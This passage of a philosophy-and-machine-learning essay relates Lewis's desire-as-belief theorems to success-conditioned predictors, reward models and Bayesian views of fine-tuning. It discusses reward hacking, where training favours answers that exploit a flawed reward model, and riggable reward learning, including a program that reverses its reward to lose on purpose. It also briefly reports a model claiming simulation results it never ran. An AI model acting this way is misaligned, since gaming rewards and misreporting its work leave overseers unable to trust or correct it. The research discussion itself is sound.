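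Without extra training for any particular task, this model matched the specialized versions of its predecessor at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and it completed more laundry and box tasks per hour. A version without these marks did worse on all the tasks. In another experiment, with T-shirts and shorts, Ai and colleagues trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the demonstrations and on all of them. The models with marks kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Models without marks could get worse when poorer data was added. We would expect this if the marks separate good behaviour from bad, because a model without them imitates the mixture.

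For some difficult tasks, Ai and colleagues also strengthen the effect of the marks with the guidance technique, using settings that correspond to powers from 2.3 to 3.2. In the example where the better action started at 1%, these powers would raise its probability to between 61% and 92%. *GigaBrain-0.5M* (2026) describes a robot model that generates its actions using a second model's predictions of both how well things will go and what the future situation will be.

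Quality scores can keep the same meaning throughout training if people apply the same standard. But a positive advantage means that an action turned out better than the developers' prediction network predicted, based on the behaviour it was trained on. The developers retrain that network after each round of practice, so a movement that has a positive advantage early on may not have one once the robot has improved.

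## Whether success-conditioned predictors escape the theorems

Developers train a success-conditioned predictor only to predict, yet its actions tend to bring about success. If its predictions are beliefs and its choices reveal desires, it looks like a working example of the agent that Lewis proved impossible. Philosophers who debate Lewis's theorems and engineers who build these models don't seem to have written about each other's work, so we have to derive the comparison from both fields' definitions.

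Lewis's premises concern a degree of desire, V(A). No output of such a model is labelled as its degree of desire for an action, so we have to choose a quantity to play that role. For a chess program that continues records of games White won, three quantities could measure its desire to castle. A is the action and G is the proposition that White wins:

| Quantity | Castling | Not castling |
|---|---|---|
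| Success given the action, P(G given A) | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| The action given success, P(A given G) | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Success given the action, once success is certain | 1 | 1 |

### The probability of success given the action

P(G given A) is the desirability of action A for someone who cares only about G. It satisfies Jeffrey's averaging rule, Invariance and conditionalization, so the only one of Lewis's premises that fails is the desire-as-belief thesis. Lewis's theorem shows that no fixed proposition has an unconditional credence equal to P(G given A) after every update. The program has desires only in the sense of desire as conditional belief, so it is not a counterexample to the theorem.

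A language model computes a conditional credence by reading the condition, so it is easy to mistake the conditional credence for a plain one. To find P(G given castling), where G is the proposition that White wins, engineers can add the castling move to the record and ask the model to predict the result. The model's answer, 0.60, is its plain credence in G after reading the move. Before it reads the move, its credence in G is 0.50, but the desirability of castling is already 0.60. Lewis's equation has to hold at both times.

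The program may not contain enough information to determine P(G given A). A network trained only on White's victories learns P(A given G), but not how often players castle in general. If developers also train it on all games, they can divide P(A given G) by P(A), which gives 0.72 / 0.60 = 1.2 for castling and 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.7 for not castling. By Bayes' rule, these ratios are the two desirabilities divided by P(G). Castling is therefore about 1.7 times as desirable as not castling, but the ratios are consistent with any overall success rate up to 83%. To get the desirabilities themselves, 0.60 and 0.35, the developers also need the program's prediction of how often White wins.

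### The probability of choosing the action

P(A given G) may seem the most natural measure of what the program wants, since the program acts on it. It also satisfies an equation like Lewis's. If we suppose that White wins, 0.72 is an ordinary credence in a fixed proposition, that White castles. Castling can then serve as its own good-A, so the two sides of the equation are the same number and match after every update.

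However, this number isn't a desirability. Suppose the 0.72 is made up of 0.50 for castling kingside and 0.22 for castling queenside. Jeffrey's averaging rule requires the desirability of castling to lie between the desirabilities of the two specific moves. But probabilities of choice add up, so castling gets a higher number than either way of doing it. A trivial truth gets 1, so no action could ever rank above it. Invariance fails too, because the number for castling rises to 1 once White has castled.

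An action's probability given success also depends on both how often the starting policy takes it and how likely it is to succeed. In the earlier example of a bad habit, an action that fails nine times in ten still had a 92% probability after conditioning on success. If that probability were a degree of desire, the system would most want to do what usually fails. The probabilities of choice rank actions by their chance of success only when the starting policy takes every action equally often. In Russo's example of the two levers, each lever's probability of choice equals its chance of success, 0.495 for one and 0.505 for the other, which makes the two quantities easy to confuse.

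### Believing in success and supposing it

Engineers give the chess program a heading that records a win for White. If we read this as something the program now believes, its credence in G is 1. P(G given A) is then also 1 for every move that White could make and still win, including blunders that some past winner survived. All these moves are only as desirable as a trivial truth, so they have desirability 0 if we set the trivial truth at zero.

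So an agent certain of success would have no reason to prefer one of these moves to another. Lewis's equation holds in this state, with G as the good-A for every move, but this is one of the trivial cases he allowed.

*Beyond Desire* defends a theory of the brain in which webs of prior "beliefs" play the roles of both belief and desire. A defender of this theory could answer that such a belief brings about an action by predicting it, without first making that action more desirable than the alternatives. This might explain why the body moves, but it leaves nothing for V to measure.

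We should instead read the program as supposing that White wins. To suppose something is to work out what else would be likely if it were true, without becoming more confident that it is true. The chess reader can suppose that White won, judge that White probably castled if so, and remain only 50% confident that White won. The 0.72 is the ratio of two of her present credences. Her other conditional credences also stay the same, so she still finds castling more desirable than not castling.

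Conditioning on success can favor different actions than being certain of success. Suppose that robots inspect half of the shirts they fold, and succeed with 90% of the shirts they inspect and 60% of the others, for an overall success rate of 75%. Conditioning on success raises the probability of inspecting from 50% to 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%, because inspecting helps. But someone already certain that a shirt would turn out well would see no point in inspecting it.

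Belief also fits the program's record poorly. In the earlier calculation, conditioning raised White's win rate to 53%, so if the program believed the heading each time, it would be certain of something that turned out false in 47% of its games. If it only supposes the heading, losing a game doesn't make it mistaken.

Gottwald and Braun describe a method that treats desired outcomes more like beliefs about the future. An agent expresses the desirability of each outcome as a probability, then updates on these probabilities with Jeffrey's rule for uncertain evidence. In effect, it picks an outcome at random according to desirability and infers which action would have led there. This ignores how achievable the outcome is. Suppose a customer gives a weight of 0.8 to having a parcel on the balcony and 0.2 to having it at the door. A drone initially tries each equally often. It always succeeds at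 the door, but it reaches the balcony only one time in ten and otherwise loses the parcel. Jeffrey's rule makes it try for the balcony 80% of the time. If we instead treat the weights as probabilities of success and condition on success, balcony attempts have a success probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and door attempts have 0.2, so the drone tries for the balcony only about 29% of the time.

A network's input doesn't show whether the words "White wins" are a report or a supposition, and a network that has read them will probably predict a White win if asked. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) distinguishes a model, which is a fixed set of trained weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text it has read. Someone could therefore say that the instance believes that White wins while the model only supposes it. But then the instance has no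 preferences between its moves, and they reappear only if we compare its predictions with those the same model makes without the "White wins" heading.

### Advantage and the dispute over Invariance

Engineers often measure an action by its advantage, P(G given A) − P(G). For someone who cares only about G, P(G) is the desirability of a trivial truth, since it measures how well she expects things to go anyway. Advantage is therefore desirability with the trivial truth fixed at zero, as in Jeffrey's theory. The two measures change differently when White castles:

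| | Before the move | After White castles |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability given castling | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Success probability of a trivial truth | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Advantage of castling | +0.10 | 0 |

Invariance, which Lewis assumed, holds for the success probability. It fails for advantage, as it does on the scale that Bradley and Stefánsson prefer. Engineers use both measures for the same system, and when the advantage of a completed movement falls to zero, they don't conclude that the robot has stopped valuing folded shirts.

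Subtracting P(G) from every action's success probability doesn't change which action is best, or the choices of a system that uses exponential weights. The result of success conditioning does depend on P(G), because it divides each advantage by P(G). If castling has an advantage of +0.10 and the alternative has −0.15, conditioning raises the probability of castling from 0.60 to 0.72 when White wins half the time overall, but only to 0.67 when White wins 85% of the time. Advantages alone therefore don't determine what a success-conditioned predictor will do.

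Switching to advantage doesn't save the desire-as-belief thesis. Russell and Hawthorne showed that even a modest principle, Good News, implies that what is good can't be true. Good News requires only that an action have a positive advantage for you once you learn that it is good. The robots that Physical Intelligence trained with the mark "Advantage: positive" avoid this problem because the mark compares the action with a network's earlier prediction. An action can therefore keep its mark after it has happened, when its advantage is zero. But the standard for "positive" changes whenever the developers retrain that network, so the mark behaves like "good" in Hájek and Pettit's indexical version of the thesis.

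### Conditioning on an action and intervening

P(G given A) measures how often success accompanies action A in the records. If A was partly a sign of something else that contributed to success, choosing A deliberately may succeed less often than the records suggest.

Suppose people teach a robot to fold shirts, half of which are thick and half thin. The people can feel the cloth, so they fold thick shirts quickly and thin shirts slowly. The robot can't feel the difference. Quick folds work on 90% of thick shirts but only 10% of thin ones, while slow folds work on 70% of either kind.

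| | Success rate in the records | Success rate if the robot always does it |
|---|---|---|
| Quick fold | 90% | 50% |
| Slow fold | 70% | 70% |

The first column gives the evidential measure V and the second gives the causal measure U. Conditioning on success follows V. It raises the probability of a quick fold from 50% to 56%, which lowers the robot's success rate from 60% to about 59%. This doesn't contradict Russo's proof that exact conditioning never makes a system worse, because the proof assumes that the recorded actions depended only on what the model can also observe. Here they also depended on how the cloth felt, which the model can't observe.

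The assumption holds when a language model learns from its own successful answers, because it chose each word from the same text it will see again. The problem can also disappear when the hidden cause is the skill of the person the model imitates. For example, castling may be a sign that White is the strong player. Once a program playing White has castled, the move becomes part of the record, and the program predicts the remaining moves of someone who is probably strong. If it can play at that level, castling leads it to play strongly.

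Luck, such as Black's blunders in the games that White won, is a separate problem that doesn't depend on any hidden cause of the recorded actions.

Newcomb's problem shows how far evidential and causal measures can differ. Suppose half the people in the records took one box, half took both, and success means leaving with at least $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the model, conditioned on success, takes one box 99% of the time, while a causal decision theorist would take both.

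Measuring the model's desires causally wouldn't make it a counterexample to Lewis's result. His original proof doesn't apply directly to desires measured this way, but Williams's version for objective chances does. The causal version of desire-as-belief that survives relies on imaging, whereas a success-conditioned predictor computes ordinary conditional probabilities.

### When the theorem would apply

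Lewis's theorem does apply to a model that also outputs a credence that "this action would be good", if that credence must equal the action's desirability after every update. Developers might want the two to match so that people can check an AI agent's reports against its choices. They might enforce this by penalizing any difference between the stated credence and the degree of desire inferred from the agent's choices.

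If the sentence always expresses the same proposition and the model conditionalizes, training cannot remove the penalty in every situation, except in trivial cases. Training could still reduce the penalty by making the model update incorrectly or use "good" differently in different situations. Developers who want neither result can ask for a conditional report instead, such as how likely success is if the agent takes the action.

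They can also compare choices with a credence about something other than goodness. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) does this by asking the model five times, in a separate context, for the probability of an event and averaging the answers. The prompt contains the evidence but no actions or payoffs. The paper then presents the model with decisions in which the right choice depends on whether the probability exceeds a threshold. For example, the model might have to decide whether to pay 100 to prevent a loss of 400, which is worthwhile only if the probability of the loss exceeds 25%. Lewis's theorem doesn't rule out this kind of consistency, because the credence is about the event, not the goodness of paying, and only has to be on the right side of the threshold.

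### An experiment with "A or good-A"

Researchers could test how a language model handles the evidence that refuted Lewis's thesis. They would describe 1,000 delivery trips to the model, including 10 on which the driver took the coast road. The coast road was good on 100 of the days, including 1 of the 10 on which the driver took it. A trip on the coast road goes well exactly when the road is good that day. A computer picks one trip at random, and the researchers tell the model to care only about whether that trip went well.

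They then measure two things:

- They ask for the probability that the coast road would have been good that day, which is P(good-A).
- They ask whether the model would rather learn that the driver took the coast road or that a random draw with an x% chance of success decided how the trip went. The value of x at which it switches is V(A).

Both figures should start at 10%. The computer now reports that the driver took the coast road or the coast road would have been good, or both. To answer Williams's doubt about whether anyone could learn only this, the researchers explain beforehand that the computer will always report whether this exact sentence is true, so the wording of the report reveals nothing more.

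The report rules out 891 trips. Of the 109 that remain, 100 were on days when the coast road would have been good, so P(good-A) should rise to 92%. But V(A) should stay at 10%, because still only 1 of the 10 coast-road trips went well. The gap is large enough to detect even if the model's answers are imprecise.

| P(good-A) after the report | V(A) after the report | What this would show |
|---|---|---|
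| 92% | 10% | The model conditionalizes and its desires match conditional beliefs, so Lewis's equation fails for it |
| 92% | 92% | The equation holds so far, but some other premise must fail |
| 10% | 10% | The equation holds only because the model ignored the evidence |
| Changes with the wording | Changes with the wording | The answers don't reveal a single state of mind to test |

If both figures rise to 92%, the researchers should next tell the model that the driver took the coast road. P(good-A) should then fall to 10%, and if it stays at 92%, the model isn't conditionalizing. If V(A) falls along with P(good-A), the model violates Invariance.

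A model could also answer 92% to the second question because it read the question as being about a choice. If the model could send a truck down the coast road on the same day, 92% would be the right estimate of the chance of success, so the researchers should ask about that choice separately. A model that gives 10% for the news and 92% for the choice is distinguishing a sign from a cause. The researchers could also replace "the coast road would have been good" with "the truck was red" and keep the same numbers. A model that fails this version too has trouble reasoning with "or" rather than with goodness.

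It also matters whether the researchers ask the questions in one conversation or in separate ones. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of related events. When they used separate conversations, the answers broke basic rules of probability in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they used one conversation, violations fell to three of the 30 cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro and one for the smaller Gemma 4 31B. But a model that has already stated its credence may repeat that number when asked about its desire in the same conversation, so the researchers should try both arrangements.

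Researchers can have some confidence that the probability a capable model states measures what guides its choices. Smolin and Wilder gave models 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three fields, such as whether to test a patient for kidney disease, and inferred a single degree of belief for each case. In the best models, one stated probability provided over 90% of the predictive power of this inferred belief. Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the prompt described the action as a bet, so the delivery experiment should also vary how it asks about desire.

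*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) offers another check. If a model's actions still help to predict the truth once we know its stated probability, the model must have information that this probability leaves out, so the stated figure isn't the belief behind the actions. Measures of desire need similar care. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a ranking to seven models' choices between pairs of outcomes, and this ranking predicted 94% of their other choices of the same kind. But the paper also reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour.

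### Whether language models conditionalize

One objection is that Lewis assumed an ideal learner who updates by conditionalization, but trained networks may not update this way. Training is a different process, since it adjusts a network's weights and can change its starting policy. Conditionalization is more like what happens when a trained model reads new evidence. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models this kind of learning as Bayesian inference about which underlying concept the text involves.

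Earlier tests found large departures from Bayes' rule. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) compared how far a model's predictions moved in response to evidence with how far they should have moved, given the model's own probabilities. In one example, a speaker expresses a taste for "social observers", and the test measures how far this shifts the model's prediction of the speaker's favourite author from Shakespeare towards Jane Austen. Larger models followed the rule more closely, but the ten models with listed figures moved only about 30% to 48% as far as they should have. All ten had fewer than 15 billion parameters and answered without any reasoning steps.

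Models estimate probabilities much more accurately when they can reason before answering. Filbry and colleagues invented worlds with eight fictional kinds of protein and gave models the exact probabilities needed to identify a sample from experiments. By the end, models that answered immediately gave the correct protein a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian investigator did. Recent open models that could reason first calculated the probabilities almost exactly, and their few errors were mostly in arithmetic. In a game of guessing an animal from yes-or-no questions, the best of these models stayed mostly consistent for up to ten answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on a harder protein task that required simulation, and sometimes reported results of simulations it had never run, but it succeeded once it could execute code.

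The delivery experiment needs only simple counting, so a current model that reasons before answering should be able to conditionalize on the computer's report. Researchers can check whether it does without deciding what its initial credences ought to be. *BASIL* (2025), for example, compares a model's stated credence after seeing the evidence with the credence that Bayes' rule gives from the model's own stated initial credences.

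Some proofs need less than full conditionalization. The argument about the chess reader who is about to learn the result assumes only that her present credence is the average of the credences she might end up with. Statisticians call this the martingale property. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that work from 2024 found language models violating it in controlled experiments. The chess argument doesn't apply to a model that violates this property.

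Russell and Hawthorne's proofs require only that the order of evidence doesn't matter and that repeating it changes nothing. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of order on models that recommend flights after seeing which flights a user chose in earlier rounds. A model trained to copy an ideal Bayesian assistant agreed with that assistant 84% of the time, and a model trained on users' actual choices agreed with it 69% of the time. Shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either model.

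Tsvilodub and colleagues also estimated the models' beliefs about the user from their internal activity. The model trained on users' choices had more information about the user's preferences than its recommendations used. So even a model whose updates don't depend on order can have beliefs that its choices don't fully reflect. For this reason, the delivery experiment measures credence and desire separately.

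If a model doesn't conditionalize, Lewis's theorem doesn't cover it, so its stated credences might match its desires without contradicting him. But the match would depend on a way of learning that Lewis would call irrational. The case of the simple success-conditioned predictor doesn't depend on this evidence, because P(G given A) and the plain credence P(G) differ before the predictor learns anything.

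The delivery experiment could also test the effect of repeating the computer's report. The report should raise P(good-A) to 92% the first time and leave it there when the model sees it again. If the probability rises further, the model is treating one piece of evidence as two, and Russell and Hawthorne's proofs don't apply to it.

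## Reward models as degrees of belief about goodness

Lewis's theorem applies to a system whose desire for a thing must always equal its credence that the thing would be good. Developers of language models already build something similar. They train a reward model, a network that scores answers to prompts, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. If a score is a degree of belief that the answer is good, the language model seems to choose by beliefs about goodness, as Lewis's opponent thought people do.

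### Scores learned from choices

Developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. They then fit the reward model to these choices with a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

P(answer 1 beats answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

This probability is the logistic function of the difference between the scores. Equal scores give 0.50, a lead of 2 gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

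Only the differences between scores affect the probabilities, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt would leave the probabilities unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute utility, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that a single score has no probabilistic meaning by itself.

A reward model's score for an answer can be converted into a credence by comparing it with the score of a reference answer. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, call an answer good if a rater would prefer it to the reference. The credence that an answer is good is then the logistic function of its score minus the reference score. To train a model to be harmless, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. For helpfulness,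 they sampled 64 answers to each prompt from the starting model and set the reference score so that about 85% of that model's answers would score below it.

The choice of reference can greatly change the credence. An answer that scores 4 points above a weak reference may score 2 points below a strong one, so the credence that it is good would be 0.98 with the weak reference and 0.12 with the strong one. If raters instead label each answer as good or bad, developers can fit the scores to those labels without a reference.

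### What the scores are credences about

A credence of this kind is a prediction about a rater's choice, and raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites studies in which raters agreed with each other 68% and 72% of the time, and with the researchers 63% and 77% of the time. A credence of 0.88 might therefore mean that about 88% of raters would prefer the answer, or that all raters would make the same choice and the network assigns a probability of 0.88 to their preferring this answer. A realist about value would also say that an answer can be bad even if every rater prefers it.

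The scores also measure how reliably raters prefer an answer, which can differ from how much better it is. Suppose one answer is the reference with a spelling mistake corrected, and 99% of raters prefer it to the reference. Another is far more useful, but 10% of raters prefer the reference because they dislike the answer's tone. The corrected answer scores 4.6 above the reference, while the more useful one scores only 2.2 above it. Lewis's equation had the same weakness in the case of Ann and Bob, where a degree of confidence had to represent how large a good was.

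*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that keeps the two apart. It gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9, and its score is the average rating:

score of A = the sum, over all ratings i, of i × P(A deserves rating i)

This has the same form as Broome's desire as expectation, with nine levels of goodness. An answer can average 5 either because the network assigns all the probability to a mediocre rating or because it splits the probability between excellent and terrible ratings. Using the most probable rating instead of the average lowered performance by 8.7% to 17.5%, mainly because it produced many ties.

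This model's probabilities come from a language model's predictions of the digits 1 to 9. Choices between answers don't determine what a 7 means, so the developers also labelled some answers as bad, normal or good and trained the network to place them in the ranges 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Many generative reward models, by contrast, write a critique before giving a verdict, which makes their judgements easier to check.

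### Training as conditioning on goodness

Korbak and colleagues point out that if developers trained a language model only to maximise its average score, the ideal result would be a model that always gives the single highest-scoring answer. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average score − β × divergence

The divergence is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of their new probability divided by their starting probability. A large β keeps the new model close to the starting one. The best possible result is

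new probability of A = starting probability of A × e^(score of A / β) / constant

Korbak and colleagues derive this formula and interpret it as a Bayesian update of the starting model. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof and notes that the result was already known in work on control as inference. The proof has two steps:

1. Combine the score and the penalty for each answer into one logarithm. The quantity to maximise becomes β times the average of log(starting probability × e^(score / β) / new probability).
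2. Up to a constant, this is −β times the divergence between the new model and the model described by the formula. A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the maximum is reached when they match.

If the score is the logarithm of P(G given A), the credence that A is good, then e^score is that credence. When β is 1, it follows by Bayes' rule that the ideal result of the training is the success-conditioned policy that Russo analyses. For other values of β, training raises the credence to the power 1/β.

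Wang and colleagues proposed training on the logarithm of this credence because the raw score gives a different result. A raw lead is the logarithm of the odds that the answer is good, so with β at 1, raw scores multiply starting probabilities by odds instead of credences. For three possible answers, the effects are:

| Lead over the reference | Credence that it is good | Starting probability | After training on the log of the credence | After training on the raw score |
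|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 35% | 4% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 30% | 37% | 16% |
| 4 | 0.98 | 20% | 28% | 80% |

The difference is largest when an answer is almost certain to be good. Wang and colleagues give an example in which one answer has a 0.99 probability of beating the reference and another has a 0.999 probability. Training on raw scores multiplies the ratio of the second answer's probability of being produced to the first's by about 10, whereas conditioning on goodness raises that ratio by only about 1%. They doubt that a reward model could reliably tell the two answers apart.

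Training on raw scores with β at 1 can still be understood as conditioning on goodness, if an answer counts as good only when it beats a reference that hardly any answer could match. The two have the same effect because, when an answer scores far below the reference, its probability of winning is almost exactly proportional to e^score.

The credence reading also gives a way to combine several aims. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of being helpful and a 0.9 chance of being harmless, while another has chances of 0.45 and 0.99. If we add the raw scores, which are log odds, the two answers get the same total, because the second answer's high score for harmlessness offsets its low score for helpfulness. Adding the logarithms of the credences is equivalent to multiplying the credences, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and about 0.45 for the second. These are the probabilities of being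 both helpful and harmless, provided the two judgements are independent given the answer.

Korbak and colleagues describe the scores as evidence that the starting model updates on. But nobody has observed that the model's next answer is good, so, as with the chess program and its heading, it makes more sense to say that the trained model answers as the starting model would on the supposition that the answer is good.

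### Whether the credences are accurate

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a probability of 80% happen about 80% of the time. Researchers measure a reward model's calibration error by grouping its predictions and averaging the gap between the predicted and observed frequencies.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for estimating the uncertainty in a reward model's scores. With base models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 on a standard benchmark. However, *RewardUQ* chose settings that gave errors below 0.05 on another dataset, so other reward models may do worse. The smaller model gave most pairs of responses a probability near 0.5 and was slightly overconfident about the rest.

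Two of these methods train several networks and average their scores, and the averaging can itself create overconfidence. If one network gives an answer a lead of 0 and another gives it a lead of 8, the average lead is 4, which corresponds to a credence of 0.98. But averaging the two credences, 0.50 and nearly 1, gives 0.75. Someone who thinks the two networks are equally likely to be right should use 0.75.

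The rating model improved with training. An ordinary language model had a calibration error of 26.7% when judging whether an answer was bad, normal or good. Training on choices between answers reduced the error to 10.6%, and training that also used the quality labels reduced it to 5.2%. Accuracy rose from 70% to 81% and then 91%.

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested reward models on prompts with four answers, one of them correct. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was weakest in mathematics and in following precise instructions, perhaps because one small error can make an otherwise good answer wrong.

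A credence should also change correctly when new data arrive, and there is less evidence about whether reward models do this. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compares five methods of learning rewards from choices and finds the lowest calibration errors for two of them, PreferenceEKF and LLMCMC. But good calibration at the end of learning doesn't show that each step followed Bayes' rule.

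One method in *RewardUQ* starts with a probability distribution over the weights of a simple scoring formula and adjusts that distribution to fit the recorded choices. Each choice adds a term to a sum, so the order of the choices makes no difference, and the method satisfies Commutativity, one of Russell and Hawthorne's two rules for updates. It violates their other rule, Idempotence, unless developers remove duplicate records, because it counts a record that appears twice by mistake as two choices.

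### Optimising a flawed score

A reward model can be well calibrated on the starting model's answers and still be badly wrong about the answers that training selects. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 answers from the starting model are level with the reference, and the reward model correctly gives each a 50% chance of being good. The remaining answer exploits a flaw. It leads the reference by 8, so the reward model is almost certain that it is good, but raters would prefer it only 10% of the time. The calibration error is less than 0.001 because such answers are rare. If training reaches the ideal result, this changes as follows:

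| Training | Share of flawed answers | Success rate according to the reward model | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 50% | 50% |
| Log of the credence, β = 1 | 0.2% | 50% | 50% |
| Log of the credence, β = 0.1 | 51% | 75% | 30% |
| Raw score, β = 1 | 75% | 87% | 20% |
| Raw score, β = 0.1 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 10% |

Conditioning once on goodness does little harm because it can at most double the flawed answer's probability relative to the others. Raising the credence to the tenth power can multiply that relative probability by about 1,000. Russo's proof that exact conditioning never makes a system worse doesn't rule this out, because the system is conditioning on success as measured by the reward model.

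Wang and colleagues observed a decline of this kind when they trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to be both helpful and harmless. They varied β and judged the results with separate evaluators. When they trained on raw scores, performance fell among the models that had moved furthest from the starting model. Training on the logarithm of the credence gave better results at every distance. However, one evaluator had learned from the same human choices as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their mistakes.

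Keeping a penalty in place may not help much more than stopping early. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at the same distance from the starting model, explicit penalties raise the scores but do not improve what the scores are supposed to measure.

### A scorer that has stopped learning

Developers often finish training the reward model before using it, so its scores stay fixed while the language model learns. This protects the reward model from one of the triviality results. Russell and Hawthorne showed that Exact Value implies that two things with different known values can never both be true. This is harmless for two complete answers to one prompt, because the language model can give only one of them, whatever their values.

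The protection doesn't cover features of an answer, because an answer can be both polite and correct. If politeness had a value of 10 and correctness a value of 20, Exact Value would imply that no answer could have both. The same problem arises for two replies in one conversation.

Lewis's own equation can also hold for complete answers. For an answer A, let good-A be the proposition that raters would prefer A to the reference, and suppose that the desirability of giving A equals the reward model's credence in good-A. Learning that the language model gave A doesn't change that credence, so Independence holds. Bradley and List separate facts from values in a similar construction. Here the fact is which answer the model gave, and the values are the raters' standards.

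As in their construction, though, the equation fails for propositions that could come true in several ways, such as "the answer is in French". Even for complete answers, it holds only because the reward model never learns anything like "the language model gave A, or raters would prefer A". Lewis's theorem concerns agents that learn, so a reward model that has stopped learning isn't a counterexample to it.

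### Learning what is good while acting

A system that keeps learning what is good while it acts has a further problem, because its actions may affect what it learns. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer as final. Success is worth 10 if banking is the right career and 1 if medicine is, because the child finds it easier to do well as a banker.

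They define two conditions that a good learning process should meet. A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the environment determine what is good, or at least how likely each standard of goodness is to be correct, and the system's experience serves only as evidence about those facts. If R is a reward function, which assigns a value to every complete course of events, then

P(R given experience) = the sum, over all environments, of P(R given the environment) × P(environment given experience)

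A process is unriggable if the reward function that the system expects to end up with, averaged over what it might learn, is the same whatever it does. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the reverse isn't always true. The child's beliefs about the parents determine which conditions hold:

| What the child believes | Chance of learning "banker" from the mother | Chance of learning "banker" from the father | Result |
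|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently | 50% | 50% | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the second case, the child can't favour banking by choosing whom to ask. But if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the choice of parent still determines which career the child comes to think is right, and no fact about the family could make both conclusions correct.

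An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another example, a coin toss decides whether a chess program plays White or Black, and the program is rewarded for winning. Before the toss, it can take an action that reverses the reward without changing its colour. This action doesn't change the probability that the program will be rewarded for a White win, so the process is unriggable. But the program will reverse the reward because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

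When the process is riggable, a system may choose an action that is worse by every standard it is considering. Suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career is right, and the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The final reward is then 9 for asking the mother and 1 for asking the father. A system that maximises its final reward will ask the mother, even though asking the father would have been better by 1 point whichever career was right.

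Armstrong and colleagues tested these ideas in a small simulated grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south and a cost of 0.1 for each step. The ordinary learner accepted whatever the first parent it visited said. The other learner tried to follow what the mother would have said if it had gone straight to her, which is uninfluenceable because nothing it does can change that. The researchers treated the mother's answer as correct:

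| Parents' answers | Ordinary learner, by its own standard | Ordinary learner, by the correct standard | Uninfluenceable learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the ordinary learner wasted time visiting the mother although it already knew what she would say. In the second, it avoided both parents and took the money, because without an answer it still gave banking a 50% chance of being right. In the third, it asked the father because he was closer.

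### Independence between actions and values

Armstrong and colleagues don't discuss Lewis's theorem, so we have to infer the connection from their definitions. Independence requires that learning that A is true leave your credence in A's goodness unchanged. Unriggability similarly requires that a system's current actions not affect the value it expects to give later to any fixed course of events.

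Lewis refuted Independence by considering someone who learns "A or good-A" while unsure whether A is true. In Armstrong and colleagues' framework, a system always knows which actions it has taken, and it chooses its future actions instead of receiving evidence about them. It also learns only from observations that its environment can produce, a limit Williams suggested for people. A learning process can therefore remain unriggable after every observation, whereas Independence can survive every update only in trivial cases.

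An uninfluenceable system can also learn what is good from advice, which is impossible in Bradley and List's construction. It learns nothing about values from choosing whom to ask, but it can learn from the answer. When the child believes that the parents agree, asking the mother leaves the child's credence that banking is the right career at 50%, and her reply then moves it to 0 or 100%.

The second case in the child's table shows that these probabilities aren't enough to detect influence. Whichever parent the child asks, the credence stays at 50% until the parent replies, just as when the parents agree. To tell the cases apart, we have to consider what the child would have learned in the same environment by asking the other parent.

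An uninfluenceable learner fits Broome's account of desire as expectation. The environment and the course of events together determine how much good to expect, and learning changes only the probability of each environment. In a riggable process, what counts as good depends on the information the system has received, much as in Hájek and Pettit's indexical version of the desire-as-belief thesis. Letting "good" vary avoids Lewis's proof, but a system that ranks plans by the standard it will have after carrying them out has a reason to choose plans that leave it with a standard that is easy to meet.

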